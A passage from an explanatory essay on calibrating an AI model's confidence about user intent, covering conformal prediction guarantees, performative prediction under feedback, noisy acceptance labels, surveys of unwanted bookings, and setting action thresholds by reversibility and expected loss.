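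The guarantee also covers only what the labels record. If the designer labels a past suggestion as right because the user accepted it, conformal prediction can guarantee that users will accept 90% of future suggestions. That acceptance rate corresponds to an accuracy of 81% at q = 0.6 and e = 0.1, and to 50% at q = 0.8 with the same e. More acceptance labels would make the guarantee more precise, but it would still cover what users accept rather than what they want.

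### When the assistant changes its own data

Conformal prediction assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones, and an assistant can break this assumption by changing how people behave. Suppose a designer collects the labelled invitations before the assistant starts booking lunches. If users then stop accepting invitations by hand because they rely on the assistant, an unanswered invitation no longer means what it did in the labelled data.

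Researchers call this *performative prediction*, meaning prediction that changes what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining on new data doesn't end the problem, because deploying the retrained model shifts behaviour again.

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) proves that the guaranteed rate falls by at most the size of the shift, measured as the largest change in the probability of any event. If deployment changes no probability by more than 5 percentage points, a 90% guarantee falls to no less than 85%.

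They also ask what a system can guarantee once retraining no longer changes it. The answer depends on L, the limit on how far behaviour shifts for a given change in the system. If L is below 1, guarantees are possible but take about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data, which is four times as much when L is 0.5 and a hundred times as much when L is 0.9. If L is 1 or more, no method can give a useful guarantee that holds in every environment with feedback that strong, though a method might still work in a particular one.

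In an experiment with real credit data and simulated applicants who adjusted their behaviour to the model, the standard method fell well below its 90% target as the adjustments grew. The alternative method retrains the model repeatedly, deploys the result and only then collects fresh cases to set the cut-off. It stayed close to 90%, but its ranges of possible answers were much wider. Similarly, a lunch assistant using this method would keep more possible intents under consideration and so ask more questions.

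Nobody has measured L for an assistant that makes suggestions, so the formula is more useful as a warning than for planning sample sizes. The remedy also needs labels collected after deployment, when many of the available labels are reactions to the assistant's own suggestions. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) describes other methods for shifting data, such as giving more weight to past cases that resemble current ones, but a designer still needs to know which answers were right.

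### Whether intent has a ground truth

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that right answers about intent don't exist in any form a designer could use. Anyone can confirm afterwards whether an agent stayed within budget, but nobody can confirm whether it did what the user wanted, because nobody can observe what was in the user's mind. Feedback is only a proxy, and it is influenced by how things turned out. Acceptance rates, they say, measure complacency and how much people will tolerate.

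Bhatia and Neuman therefore object to calling intent "verified", as Mastercard and Google do in the name of their *Verifiable Intent* standard for purchases by AI agents. The standard reliably ties a purchase to an approved amount, merchant and time, but it can't establish that the user wanted that particular item. Bhatia and Neuman would have systems report whether an action passes the rules and, separately, give an estimate of intent that is explicitly uncertain. They doubt that anyone can properly tune a threshold for that estimate, so they would set the threshold mainly by how reversible the action is.

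Their position paper has no experiments, but researchers can test its central claim with several existing methods for finding out what users want.

One way to check a threshold is to assign the goal, so that the right answer is known. In the robot study, researchers told people which groceries to shelve. Matsnev started with complete requests and removed details from half of them. Such tests can measure how often a system recovers a known goal, how well its confidence matches its accuracy, and how often people accept wrong suggestions. But a person who is told to want a particular lunch has little reason to object to the wrong one, so acceptance rates may not carry over to real use. Assigned goals also leave out users who haven't decided what they want. Matsnev acknowledges that the ambiguity in his test is artificial and calls for tests in which it arises naturally.

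Delayed corrections from real use can reveal errors that a user's initial acceptance hid. If a user accepts a lunch booking on Monday, then cancels it on Wednesday and writes "I never wanted this", the assistant has good evidence that the acceptance was wrong. The absence of a correction doesn't establish that a booking was right, because some users put up with an unwanted lunch. A cancellation without a reason may also mean that the user's plans changed.

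A follow-up survey can partly fill this gap. Suppose users cancel 9% of 400 lunch bookings as unwanted, and the designer asks 100 of the users who didn't cancel, in neutral wording, whether they had wanted the lunch. If 14 say they hadn't, and each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, then about 5% of the uncancelled bookings were unwanted, which brings the total to about 14% of all bookings. The standard error on the 5% is about 4 percentage points, so a real survey would need many more people.

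Bhatia and Neuman recommend keeping a permanent record of every action a system has to reverse, as aviation does with near misses. They intend the record to keep developers careful, because they suspect developers will be tempted to let agents guess more when actions are easy to reverse. They haven't tested this suspicion, but the record would also be useful for calibration.

Randomising suggestions can show how much to discount acceptances overall, but not whether a particular user wanted a particular lunch. It also doesn't reveal misunderstandings that affect both suggestions equally, such as reading "Friday" as Friday of next week.

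Bhatia and Neuman are right that none of this proves what one user wanted on one occasion, but calibration only requires the share of right guesses across many cases. Noisy labels can provide this if the designer knows how noisy they are, and the accuracy formula uses acceptances in this way. However, the noise rates come from retests, assigned goals and experiments, each of which may not match real use. The ground truth is therefore imperfect and hard to obtain, though that doesn't mean there is none. A designer can defend a threshold of 0.8 much more easily than one of 0.98, because a few percentage points of unnoticed label error would exceed the 2% chance of a wrong guess that the higher threshold allows.

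Reversibility is a sensible starting point for setting thresholds because it is easy to judge, but it can't replace an estimate of the loss from an unwanted action. Losing a five-dollar deposit and revealing a home address to a stranger are both irreversible, but only revealing the address justifies great caution.

Doing nothing can also cause an irreversible loss, as Bhatia and Neuman's main example shows. An agent pays a deposit to reserve a flat, and the user forfeits the deposit if the application isn't completed. The letting agency's software then requires the user's full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor correctly stops the agent, and the user loses the deposit. Bhatia and Neuman propose showing the user the choice before stopping the agent, and letting the user decide which loss to accept. A threshold based only on whether the agent's next action is reversible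 would miss the loss from stopping. The loss calculation includes it because it compares acting with the alternatives.

Setting thresholds by reversibility still requires calibrated confidence scores. Requiring 0.98 confidence for irreversible actions offers little protection if the assistant reports 0.98 in cases where it is right 70% of the time. Until a designer has enough trustworthy labels to check such high scores, the assistant should ask before any irreversible action whenever the user is reachable, however confident it is.
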